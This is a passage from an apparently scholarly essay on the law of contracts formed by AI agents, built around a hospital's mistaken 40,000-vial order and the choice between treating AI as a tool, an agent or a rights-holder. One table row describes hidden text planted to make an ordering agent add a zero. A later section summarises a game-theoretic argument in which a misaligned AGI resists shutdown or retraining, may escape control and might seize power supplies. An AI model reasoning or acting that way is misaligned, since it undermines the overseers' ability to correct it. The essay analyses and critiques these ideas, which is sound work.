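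Mauritius's new Act also lets people withdraw their own input errors, so a clerk who mistypes an order has a remedy under it, but a hospital whose AI agent gets the number wrong has to look to other law. Other countries may go further. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one.

### The hospital's order under both regimes

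Suppose first that the supplier has never dealt with the hospital, it often sells 40,000 vials at a time, and $12 is an ordinary price. Under UETA, the two agents formed a contract, and the order counts as the hospital's act. Nobody mistyped anything and the message arrived as sent, so the hospital has to rely on the law of mistake. It would probably lose because the supplier had no reason to suspect an error.

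The Model Law leads to the same result. Articles 5 and 7 make the order valid and attribute it to the hospital. Article 8 doesn't help the hospital, because a reasonable supplier would have seen nothing odd in the order. In a state that left article 8 out, the hospital could rely only on the domestic law of mistake.

If the hospital lost, it might owe less than $480,000. If it had refused the delivery, American sales law would generally let the supplier claim the full price only if the supplier could not reasonably resell the vials. Otherwise, the supplier could usually claim the contract price less the market price, plus its incidental costs. With a market price of $10 a vial, the difference on 40,000 vials would be $80,000. If the price difference would not fully compensate the supplier, it could sometimes claim lost profit instead.

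The table changes one fact at a time. The outcomes are likely ones, since a court would look at all the circumstances.

| Fact changed | UETA and the American law of mistake | Model Law with article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's sales staff know that the hospital has bought about 4,000 vials every quarter for three years | The hospital has a good case, because the supplier had reason to know of the error | The supplier's knowledge is easy to prove; the hospital must still show that it could not reasonably have expected the order |
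| The agent ordered 4,000, software changed it to 40,000 in transmission, and only the hospital followed an agreed check that would have caught this | The hospital can escape the order without proving what the supplier knew | The agreed check may decide the matter; otherwise the hospital must meet both conditions |
| A hospital clerk typed 40,000 into the supplier's automated order page, which offered no chance to correct it | The clerk's error is probably reversible, given prompt notice and no benefit from the goods | Article 8 does not cover human typing errors; other electronic commerce law may |
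| The supplier planted hidden text that made the agent add a zero | The hospital should escape, because the supplier caused the error; fraud law may also apply | The hospital should escape, because the supplier knew |
| An outsider planted the text, and the order looked normal | The hospital probably has to honour the order | The hospital probably has to honour the order |
| Both sides had signed a contract requiring a named person to approve orders above $50,000, and nobody approved this one | The hospital has a strong case under the contract | The hospital has a strong case, because attribution follows the agreed procedure |

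The approval clause makes the biggest practical difference because the hospital no longer has to prove what anyone expected or knew. But an agreed procedure can also work against the hospital, for example if it has accepted a trading platform's rules that attribute every order from an account to the account holder.

The condition about the hospital's own expectations may cause trouble as people understand agents better. Everybody who uses a language model knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. If knowing that meant the hospital could have expected this order, article 8 would hardly ever protect a user of AI, even though UNCITRAL wrote it mainly for unpredictable systems. Courts should therefore ask whether the hospital could have expected this particular order. Even then, if published tests showed that its model added a zero to one order in fifty, and the hospital set no cap, a judge might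 reasonably decide that the hospital took the risk. The same argument is available under the American law of mistake.

### What the supplier's AI "knew"

Now suppose that nobody on the supplier's sales staff remembers the hospital, but its records show three years of orders for 4,000 vials each. The supplier's agent had access to those records and recorded in its log that the new order was ten times the usual size. No employee read the log before the vials shipped. Did the supplier know?

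UNCITRAL treats an automated system as a tool with no mind of its own, so information in the agent's log is not knowledge in the ordinary sense. The drafters considered having courts infer a party's state of mind from how it designed and deployed its system. They dropped the idea because legal systems and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges. UETA has no rule on this either.

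A judge could look at what the supplier's staff knew when they set up the agent. The hospital would then usually lose, because the staff could not have known about an order placed months later. The judge could instead treat the supplier as knowing everything in its records and logs. That would help the hospital, but it would be hard on a firm whose systems store millions of messages. A third possibility is to ask what a competent sales clerk would have noticed with the same messages and records.

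The clerk test seems best. It fits article 8, under which the hospital can win by proving what the supplier ought to have known. It also avoids rewarding the supplier for replacing its clerk with a machine, since a clerk would have noticed the odd order and had to query it. Article 10 gives this argument some support, though UNCITRAL did not write the article for this purpose.

Because the clerk test holds suppliers to a fixed human standard, it becomes more lenient, relative to what they can do, every time the models improve. An AI agent may spot patterns in the hospital's orders that no clerk would see, and the hospital will argue that a supplier with such a capable system should have to use it. A drafting group could adopt the clerk test as a minimum and let courts expect more of a supplier whose system flagged the problem.

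### The dispute over new contract law

Dickinson would leave most of this to judges. *Law Proofing the Future* concludes that legal changes made in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". Dickinson compares good law to well-written computer code, which people can reuse in situations its author never considered, and warns that early regulation may lock in early designs. The article's chapter on AI covers defamation, liability and consumer protection, not contracts made by AI agents, so its case for leaving contract law alone rests on its general argument.

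UETA is fairly good evidence for that argument. Its short, general definition dates from 1999 and still fits agents far more capable than a bookseller's website. UETA was itself prompted by new technology, but it meets Dickinson's standard well, as do articles 5 and 7 of the Model Law. Article 8 is a harder case because, as UNCITRAL concedes, it departs from the usual aim of applying the same contract law whatever medium the parties use.

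The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, is much less confident in the old rules. In April 2026 it publicised a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026). The AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their warning that courts and regulators will apply doctrines "not designed for autonomous AI agents", and that the results are likely to be expensive, fragmented and hard to predict.

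Part of the worry is consent. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* explains that the law of online contracts developed around human actions such as browsing, reviewing and clicking. With an AI agent, the user's part in the deal is spread over an instruction given last month, some settings and perhaps a final prompt. This raises the question of whether the hospital agrees to arbitrate disputes when its agent accepts the supplier's standard terms, which include an arbitration clause.

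A human clerk with authority to accept the terms could generally bind the hospital to a clause that nobody there had read, so using an AI agent leaves the hospital no worse off. The objection is stronger for consumers, because many of the laws that protect them depend on showing information to a person. A disclosure that only a shopping agent reads may satisfy the wording of such a law without helping the buyer.

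The other part is ratification, in which a principal accepts an unauthorised deal afterwards, usually with knowledge of the main facts. Vaughn (2026), in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, reports the paper's concern that companies could become bound in this way by deals outside the limits they set for their agents. (Vaughn's article appears to be machine-written, so it is weak evidence of the paper's detailed argument.) If the hospital's stock system booked in all 40,000 vials and the pharmacy started using them before anyone saw the invoice, the supplier would call that ratification. A court would ask what the hospital knew when it accepted the goods, and again perhaps nobody knew anything. This is a real gap by the test above.

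Vaughn also describes a warning that one flaw could cause the same error in millions of purchases and lead to class actions. This is a reason to expect large disputes, but it doesn't show that courts would handle them badly. A class action decides many similar claims together, so it could settle a common question faster than separate lawsuits.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has an interest in this dispute. It is promoting a Legal Context Protocol, which its paper *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* presents as a way to make legal terms easy for agents to find and verify, and it would presumably gain if businesses built their agents around private arrangements of that kind. In the paper's summary, the AAA does not call for a new contract statute either. It asks the companies building agentic commerce to create the missing infrastructure themselves. So the AAA and Dickinson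 disagree less about legislation than about whether businesses can wait for judges.

Dickinson has the stronger argument on formation and attribution, where the existing rules already give clear answers. The AAA is right that rules about knowledge and ratification depend on what a person knew or approved, and that such facts may be missing. But a legislature could fill those gaps with a few sentences, without writing a separate contract code for AI.

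A larger problem is how to divide the loss from an agent's wrong purchase among the consumer, the trader and the company that provided the agent. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the European think tank CERRE, points out that existing rules give little guidance on this. Similarly, if the hospital owes the supplier $80,000, neither UETA nor the Model Law determines whether it can recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. That depends on the hospital's contract with that company and on liability law.

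### The European Commission's choice

The European Commission has been deciding whether to legislate or offer guidance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported on a discussion paper for an October 2025 forum. The options included bringing UNCITRAL's Model Law into EU law and using softer tools, such as recommendations and voluntary contract terms. An outside study due in 2026 was to guide the next steps.

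The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* lists a *Study on Novel forms of contracting in the Digital Economy*, dated 1 June 2026, along with a final report on digital contracts from May and two studies from November 2025. For now the Commission is pursuing non-binding measures. Its expert group on AI contracting began work in July 2026, and the Commission wants the group's help with model contract terms and a guide to choosing an AI contracting system. It has scheduled public webinars for 9 and 10 December. The European Law Institute, which is preparing its own model terms, will speak at the first.

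The EU's reluctance to legislate on automated contracting may be as much political as legal. MLex's *EU interested in automated contracting but new regulation unlikely, report shows* summarises a report that found interest in guidance but also "regulatory fatigue" among member states, which makes legislation unlikely in the short term. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* also makes a legal case for restraint. It argues that the EU's main consumer laws are already fairly ready for automated contracting because their wording is technology-neutral.

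The model terms could include an approval limit or a rule on what each side's system "knew". But a supplier that profits when customers' agents order too much has little reason to sign a contract that would let those customers return the goods.

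## Deciding whether the AI is a tool, an agent or a party

A statute is harder for a supplier to avoid than a model contract term, which it can refuse to sign. Anyone drafting a statute has to decide the AI's legal status early, because the rules on authority, liability and assets depend on it. A legislature has four main options.

| Legal position of the AI | Whose contract is it? | Who pays if it goes wrong? | Whose assets are at stake? |
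|---|---|---|---|
| Its user's tool | The user's | The user, who may have a claim against the developer | The user's |
| Its user's legal agent | The user's, if the AI had authority or appeared to have it | The user within that authority; beyond it, in principle, the AI | The user's, plus anything the law makes the AI hold |
| Manager of a company that people own | The company's | The company | The company's; owners normally lose only what they invested |
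| Holder of contract rights in its own name | The AI's | The AI | The AI's |

Suppose again that the supplier loses $80,000 on the hospital's order for 40,000 vials. If the AI is a tool, the order is the hospital's own act and the hospital has to rely on the law of mistake. If the AI is a legal agent, the hospital can also argue that its agent had authority to buy only 4,000 vials. That argument would succeed unless the hospital had led the supplier to believe otherwise. A human agent who exceeds his authority is generally liable to the other side, but an AI with no money can't pay, so the supplier would bear the loss. Calling the AI an agent could therefore move the loss from the buyer to the seller, perhaps without the drafters intending it.

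Now suppose the hospital had set up a purchasing company with the AI as its manager. The company would owe the $80,000, and if it had only $50,000, the supplier would normally lose the other $30,000. The supplier would face the same shortfall if the AI had bought the vials in its own name and had only $50,000.

### The argument for treating the AI as a tool

Deborah DeMott wrote the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, as its sole Reporter. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), DeMott describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Mik (2026) reasons in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that agency is a continuing relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty, works under the principal's control, and is liable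 for losses it causes, so it needs assets to pay for them. An AI system is not a person and owns nothing. Its technical complexity doesn't change that, because legislatures decide who has legal capacity.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the *Restatement* excludes computer programs only "at present", which leaves some room to include them later. Some scholars have proposed treating AI systems as "constructive agents", and Kolt suggests a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the system becomes more autonomous. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), Simon Chesterman argues nearly the reverse. Because agency law presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility, he thinks it stops being useful just when AI becomes fast, autonomous and opaque.

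DeMott would still borrow one idea, apparent authority. If a business presents an AI system as able to make contracts for it, people who reasonably rely on that should be able to hold the business to the contract, whatever its private instructions were. Mik doubts this adds much, because if the AI is a tool, its user is liable anyway. Apparent authority also requires the other side to see two entities, a representative and the business behind it, but a shopper who uses a bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website and not as a separate entity.

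Mik's objection is even stronger when both sides use AI. No one at the supplier read the messages about the vials, so no one there formed a belief about the hospital's agent. A court could ask what a competent sales clerk would have believed, but it would then be applying a new rule, even if it kept the old rule's name.

Agency law would also treat principals as knowing what their agents know, if it is material to the agents' duties. This would settle what the supplier knew when its AI logged an order ten times the usual size, and DeMott thinks that imputed knowledge could simplify litigation. DeMott also warns that it could be too broad, since a business might be deemed to know everything its AI had processed or could have inferred. Mik adds that information is hard to extract from a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training. A line in a log is much easier to find. Drafters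 could impute to the business what its system recorded about the transaction, but not what the system might have inferred, without making the system a legal agent.

### Turning agency law into software requirements

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, agree in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) that agency law does not fit software directly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent agrees to the principal's control, while software does not agree to anything. But Desai and Riedl think agency law provides a good list of what can go wrong. Human agents can exceed their authority, put their own interests first and hide information. Engineers can treat each of these as a harm that the software must prevent.

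To limit an AI agent's authority, Desai and Riedl rely on application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is the set of requests that one program will accept from another. A human buyer can phone any supplier and promise anything, but an AI agent that can order only through an API can place only the orders the API accepts. The hospital's ordering system could therefore reject a request for 40,000 vials before it reached the supplier. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's methods of disciplining human agents. That is probably right where the controls apply, but an AI agent with an email account can accept an offer by email, bypassing the ordering system.

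Loyalty is harder to ensure. Developers already train models to avoid harmful behaviour, a practice called value alignment, but Desai and Riedl find that it omits the duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and they propose adding them. Suppose the hospital's agent came from a marketplace that earns a commission from sellers. The agent could stay within its limits and say nothing false, yet still steer the hospital to whichever seller pays the highest commission. Since software can't owe a legal duty, a statute would have to put the duty of loyalty on the company that supplies the agent.

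Desai and Riedl also want the agent to explain its actions afterwards, so that users can correct mistakes, and beforehand, so that users can stop them. A message reading "about to order 40,000 vials for $480,000" would have been enough for the hospital to stop the order, if somebody had read it.

This approach doesn't determine who pays when the software fails. It works best with the tool position, under which the order binds the hospital, but the hospital can recover its losses from a vendor whose product lacked a basic quantity check.

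### Companies, and AI agents with no traceable owner

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Luna runs, already comes close to the company option because a human-owned company is behind it. Company law supplies most of what a counterparty needs: a legal entity to sue, assets to seize and a procedure for insolvency. A legislature would mainly have to decide how much of the management people may hand over to an AI and how much capital the company must hold.

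Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan which suggests that such a company might lack a human whom the law can hold to account. Law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including the Roman *universitas*, the corporation, the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. In every case, Rajagopalan argues, they acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act for themselves but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them. Rajagopalan therefore considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient, and would have lawmakers concentrate on enforcement. For the company option, this suggests requiring every AI-managed company to name a human officer with power to stop the system.

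An AI agent that nobody will admit to owning has no such officer. In *Charter of the AI Forest*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), Boddy and colleagues compare AI agents to dogs and wolves, sorting them by how dangerous they are and how closely tied to an owner. Medieval English forest law had different remedies for different canines, and they propose the same for AI. An agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar", an identifier showing what it can do and who answers for it. An agent with no identifiable principal could incorporate, but it would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. They think some ownerless agents would choose to incorporate to get that access.

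The collar would be useful in ordinary commerce, since the supplier could check who was behind an order before shipping. Incorporation is less certain to work. It attracts an ownerless agent only if network operators can keep unregistered agents out, and an agent that can use stolen credentials may not need to register. If an insurer is willing to write the policy, insurance might partly meet Rajagopalan's concern, because an insurer is a business that courts can find and has a strong interest in watching what it insures.

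### A game between people and a misaligned AGI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for giving AGI contract rights in its own name because they think trade under enforceable contracts would make people and AGI less likely to try to destroy each other.

They have in mind an AGI that has goals that conflict with people's, can predict how people will respond to it, and has moderate power. Moderate power means it has some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a fight. The AGI only has to act in ways that tend to bring about its goals, and it need not be conscious.

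Under present law such a system is its developer's property. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI cannot achieve its goals once it is off, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

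| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking either way, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

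Only the order of the numbers matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than having to defend, that fighting destroys resources, and that it destroys the most when both sides attack. They acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would help only with some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a transfer from people to an AI that obeys while they exploit it. The payoffs change from 0 for the AI and 5,000 for people to 1,500 and 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, and people still do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it. But if exploiting an obedient AI is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey,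 which leaves people with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. The AI also has reason to expect people to take the right away later, since they lose whatever it gains from the right.

### How small trades could replace an attack

A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. But under present law the customer could refuse to provide the computing power, and the AI's owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned.

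Suppose each side gets 1 if neither performs its half of such a bargain, and 3 if both do. Without a court, a side that cheats while the other performs gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so both cheat. With a court, the cheat has to pay damages and each side ends up with 2, so performing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

A payoff of 3 looks trivial next to 5,000, but the parties can trade again and again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001. The larger game then looks like this:

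| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If one side trades, the other now does best by trading too. Salib and Goldstein add property rights so that the AI can keep what it earns, and the right to sue in tort so that nobody can get better terms from it by threatening to destroy it. They would not give it rights to improve itself, copy itself or keep its affairs private, because these rights would probably make people less safe. They take no firm position on political rights.

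Salib and Goldstein cite corporations as a precedent because they already have these private rights. Rajagopalan's history weakens the comparison, because a corporation's contracts could always be traced to human officeholders. An AGI with its own rights would have no such officeholders, so the law would have to rely entirely on incentives.

### Does the AI have a stable future to protect?

Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic is fragile because their model sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, regardless of what it earned from earlier trades. A real attacker would presumably keep those earnings, so it would compare the 5,000 with what it could earn from future trades.

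They also ignore discounting, writing in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is wrong if the discounting is heavy enough. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the round before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. At *d* = 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more however long the game lasts.

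The fraction can also stand for the chance that the trading relationship survives to the next round, so the assumption of stable goals matters. Luna's underlying model changed within eight months of the shop's opening. An AI that traded once a day and expected its developer to replace it after seven months would anticipate about 210 trades, worth 630 in all, so it would have little to lose by attacking.

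Salib and Goldstein could reply that their package would prevent this, since a developer that deleted a rights-holding AI would be liable in tort. The reply is fair, but it makes the proposal more expensive, because developers would have to keep old and poorly aligned systems running or pay damages for deleting them. The ratio of 5,000 to 3 is also only illustrative. If a war would destroy most of what the winner hoped to seize, far fewer trades would be enough.

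Trust is also a difficulty because, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, attacking remains the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. Let *V* be the value of long-run trade and *p* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is better only if *p* is below (*V* − 5,000)/(*V* − 4,000). If *V* is 5,001, its value after 1,667 rounds, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack is enough to make attacking better. If *V* is 10,000, trading is better unless the chance of attack is above 83%. The argument therefore holds only if trade is worth much more than an attack, which Salib and Goldstein expect it to be.

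Some evidence from human affairs links trade with peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. There are large exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which traded heavily with each other before going to war in 1914. This is decent evidence about people, but it may not carry over to AI systems, because people cannot copy themselves and mostly expect to be alive next year.

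### Could a court bind it?

A judgment is useful only if the court can identify the debtor and reach its assets. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems. If one copy of an AI signs a contract while a thousand identical copies are running, a court has to decide whether all of them owe the debt. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker. That would help the game theory, but a bailiff still wouldn't know which account to freeze.

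They would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to log how it uses computing power, give regulators copies of its weights, and avoid improving itself without human oversight. Courts could fine it or ban it from certain transactions. Fines should reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, because the violation may do no immediate harm. These powers are sensible as long as the AI still depends on human institutions. The AI also has to believe that human judges would rule in its favour against human defendants, and no court has a record that supports that belief.

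A more basic objection is that law makes no difference here. Realists in international relations hold that states follow law only when it suits them, and an AGI might do the same. Salib and Goldstein answer that AI companies, judges and police do follow domestic law, so a judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract on game-theoretic grounds alone. They add that even if law changed no one's incentives, recognising AI contracts would signal that people meant to cooperate, which helps when each side fears an attack by the other.

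### Would people still have anything to sell?

At first people could sell computers, energy and land. Once those had changed hands, trade would depend on human work.

Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so she hires Betty, who takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers while it does something more valuable.

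Whether it does so depends on what the AI is short of. It can copy itself, so it may not be short of time. If it is short of specialised chips, people are useful because they can work without them. If it is short of energy, people compete with it because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein admit that their argument fails in that case and that the AI would have an incentive to seize the power supply. They reply that a more capable AI might also build fusion reactors and end the shortage, which may eventually happen, but people would have to survive until then.

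Comparative advantage also does not determine wages, and an AI might offer Betty less than she needs to live on. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy from this trade, but they agree that nothing guarantees it.

### Would rights make a dangerous AI stronger?

One objection to giving AIs property rights is that they could buy weapons, influence and computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make little difference if an AI is weak, because people can control it anyway, or if it is extremely powerful, because it can win a conflict with people regardless. For AIs in between, they argue that conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They concede that the delayed conflict could be worse if the AI had used the time to become unbeatable.

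This reply depends largely on the claim that conflict is otherwise practically certain, which follows from the payoffs they chose. If better training or containment would have kept the AI under control, giving it property could make it unmanageable. Anyone who thinks control has a good chance of working should therefore be much less willing to grant the rights.

They also doubt that rights, once granted, would be impossible to withdraw, because people would quickly unite to override AI rights if an AI tried to seize power. This is in tension with the rest of their argument, in which the AI cooperates because it expects its rights to last. If one bad incident involving another AI could end those rights, it has less reason to rely on them. A rule that only the offending AI loses its rights would reduce the problem, provided legislators kept to it even when frightened.

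### Which facts favour each option, and which choices can be undone

For an order like the hospital's, the facts support treating the system as a tool. An identifiable organisation set the system to work, chose its limits, receives the goods and can pay. For tort law, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) similarly separates pure tool use from collaborative planning, in which user and system shape the plan together, and from autonomous drift. It would leave pure tool cases to ordinary law on defective products and warnings. The more often agents drift from their instructions in ways that neither users nor developers could foresee, the less fair it is to leave the whole loss with the user.

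Legal agency would become more attractive if counterparties treated AI systems as separate representatives with limited powers, and if each system were insured. Without insurance, the supplier has nobody to claim against when the AI exceeds its authority. The company option suits an AI that runs a continuing business with many creditors, as long as there is still a person who can be questioned and can replace the AI.

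Drafters would want much more evidence before giving AIs contract rights in their own name. They would want to know that such systems keep the same goals for years, that courts can identify them and seize their assets, that they continue to buy human work, and that their developers can no longer reliably control them. Salib and Goldstein would not wait for all of this. They want rights in place before AI reaches moderate power, partly because an early grant is a more convincing signal, and they think the best time may be as soon as AIs can benefit from using the rights. A legislature has reason to act early if it shares their view of the danger, but not if it only wants to settle the rules for purchase orders.

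The tool position is the easiest to change, because it is roughly where the law already stands and it creates no new rights-holder. A legislature can also repeal a legal-agent rule for future deals, although the old rule would still have to govern existing contracts. Ending an AI-managed company takes more work, but people can appoint a human manager or wind the company up. Existing law covers how creditors are paid and what the owners receive. One jurisdiction may also be able to test such companies first, as a proposal in Delaware would.

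Contract rights held by the AI itself are the hardest to reverse. By the time a legislature decided to repeal them, AI systems might own property, owe money and employ people. Repeal would then amount to confiscation and hurt everyone with an unfinished contract with an AI. Boddy and colleagues' incorporated agents raise a smaller version of the same problem, since a company with no owner has nobody to receive what is left after its debts are paid. A statute that allows either arrangement should specify from the start who takes over the contracts and who gets the money if the permission ends.

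## Choosing who drafts, and running the process

The choice of drafters affects both what the group knows and what it wants. Suppose a legislature decides that the hospital's purchasing agent is a tool, and wants a short statute on who pays when such an agent orders ten times too much. A committee of commercial lawyers could write it, but they may not know that a payment system can refuse any sum above a cap. Most engineers who know this work for companies that would lose money if the statute made vendors bear the loss.

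Three bodies have organised this kind of work differently. At UNCITRAL, governments decide. At the Uniform Law Commission (formally the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws), which wrote UETA, lawyers appointed by the American states decide. For the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, a regulator picked independent experts to write the text.

### UNCITRAL's working group

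States send delegates to the working group, and UNCITRAL's secretariat prepares the drafts they discuss. The group began formal work on automated contracting at its autumn 2022 session. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) lists delegations at that session from 46 member states, 40 observer states and 14 international non-governmental organisations. Most of the 14 organisations represent lawyers, notaries, arbitrators or traders, and none is an AI developer or an engineering society. States could include engineers in their delegations, but nothing in the report suggests they had to.

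Someone at the session noticed the gap and suggested a separate meeting with people who design, operate and use automated systems. The delegates also worked from an invented case, a "smart warehouse" whose licensed software forecasts stock levels and orders from suppliers. The warehouse's situation is very close to the hospital's. They also used a real dispute, *B2C2 v Quoine*, in which Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to a contract formed by an automated system. Cases like these help lawyers reason about a rule, but lawyers can't learn from them how often the software fails.

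The secretariat can also consult outside experts. According to UNCITRAL's note on its working practice (2009), the secretariat need not follow their advice and generally issues no report of their meetings. If an engineer warned that a definition would not work and the secretariat kept it anyway, outsiders might never find out why.

Member states take decisions by consensus, which means that nobody formally objects or asks for a vote. By 2009 the Commission had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on when to move its secretariat to Vienna. A state that dislikes a provision can record its reservation and let the text pass, or demand a vote, but it has no veto. Observer organisations may speak and circulate proposals but take no part in the decision.

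This method probably makes the result easier for very different legal systems to accept, but it also tends to leave out disputed points. In 2022 some delegates argued that people should be able to know when they are dealing with an automated system, and others pointed out that a machine's processing power might affect what its user "knows". Neither point became a rule in the Model Law. UNCITRAL also lets delegates put square brackets around a provision they cannot agree on, as they did with article 8, so every legislature that considers the Model Law has to repeat the argument.

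### The Uniform Law Commission, and its 2026 agenda

The Uniform Law Commission has more than 300 commissioners. They receive no salary and must be members of the bar when first appointed, according to the 2026 report of the Virginia Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation. A study committee first looks into whether a subject needs a uniform law. If the executive committee approves the project, it goes to a drafting committee with a chair, several commissioners and a reporter, who is usually a law professor.

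The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* describes meetings that are open to the public and where everyone present may join the discussion. The American Bar Association sends advisers, and interested groups send observers. On committees for the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American statute on sales and payments, advisers and observers regularly outnumber commissioners by two or three to one. But only the commissioners on the committee can vote, so an engineer who attends as an observer can argue for changes to the text but not vote on them.

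The bylaws require at least two years of drafting and two readings before the full Commission, which debates each draft line by line. Each state then casts one vote, and approval requires a majority that includes at least twenty states. Revising one article of the Uniform Commercial Code takes four years on average, and legislatures can still refuse the result. Governors can also veto it, as Virginia's did in 2025 with a bill containing the Uniform Easement Relocation Act of 2020.

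There is no sign that the Uniform Law Commission has a project on AI agents. In February 2026 it announced new drafting committees on deed fraud and on who keeps the pets after a divorce, and study committees on subjects such as car subscriptions (Uniform Law Commission, *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026)). The Commission's *Study Committees* lists only one committee devoted to AI, which concerns state governments' own use of it. The Commission announced that committee in September 2023, according to CDIA, a trade association, and it was still at the study stage in spring 2026. None of the acts that commissioners approved or debated at the July meeting dealt with AI agents (Stradley Ronon, *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026)).

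If the Commission appointed a drafting committee on AI agents in January 2027, the two-year minimum and the July meetings would put approval in 2029 at the earliest. After that, 49 states would have to amend their versions of UETA.

The Commission may be able to move faster by adding an official comment to UETA instead of amending it. One of the February projects, a joint committee with the American Law Institute on cheque and wire fraud, is on a "fast track" and may recommend new official comments or commentary without any change to the statute. A new comment on section 10 of UETA could explain what happens when a user's own AI agent makes the error. No legislature would need to act, and courts often take such comments seriously, though they would not have to follow it.

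### The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that build general-purpose models, which underlie most AI agents. Legislators added these duties late and left much of the detail to a voluntary code. Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to have the code ready by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could write binding common rules itself, so companies that disliked the drafts couldn't count on escaping regulation by stalling.

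The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the drafting process on 30 September with nearly 1,000 of them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how the Office divided them into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with the most capable models, which might pose "systemic risk", with one group each for assessing the risks, reducing them by technical means, and governance inside the companies. The Office selected each group's chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts with the Office's support.

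The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and the working groups met to discuss it in the week of 18 November. The chairs received 354 written submissions on it, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and still finished a second draft by 19 December. Participants had until 15 January 2025, over the Christmas period, to comment on the second draft. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but appeared on 11 March, with 19 days for written comments. The final Code followed on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

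In a closing letter, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC posted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and more than 1,600 responses. That is only slightly more than one response per stakeholder over three drafts, so most participants cannot have commented on all three.

| | UNCITRAL | Uniform Law Commission | EU Code |
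|---|---|---|---|
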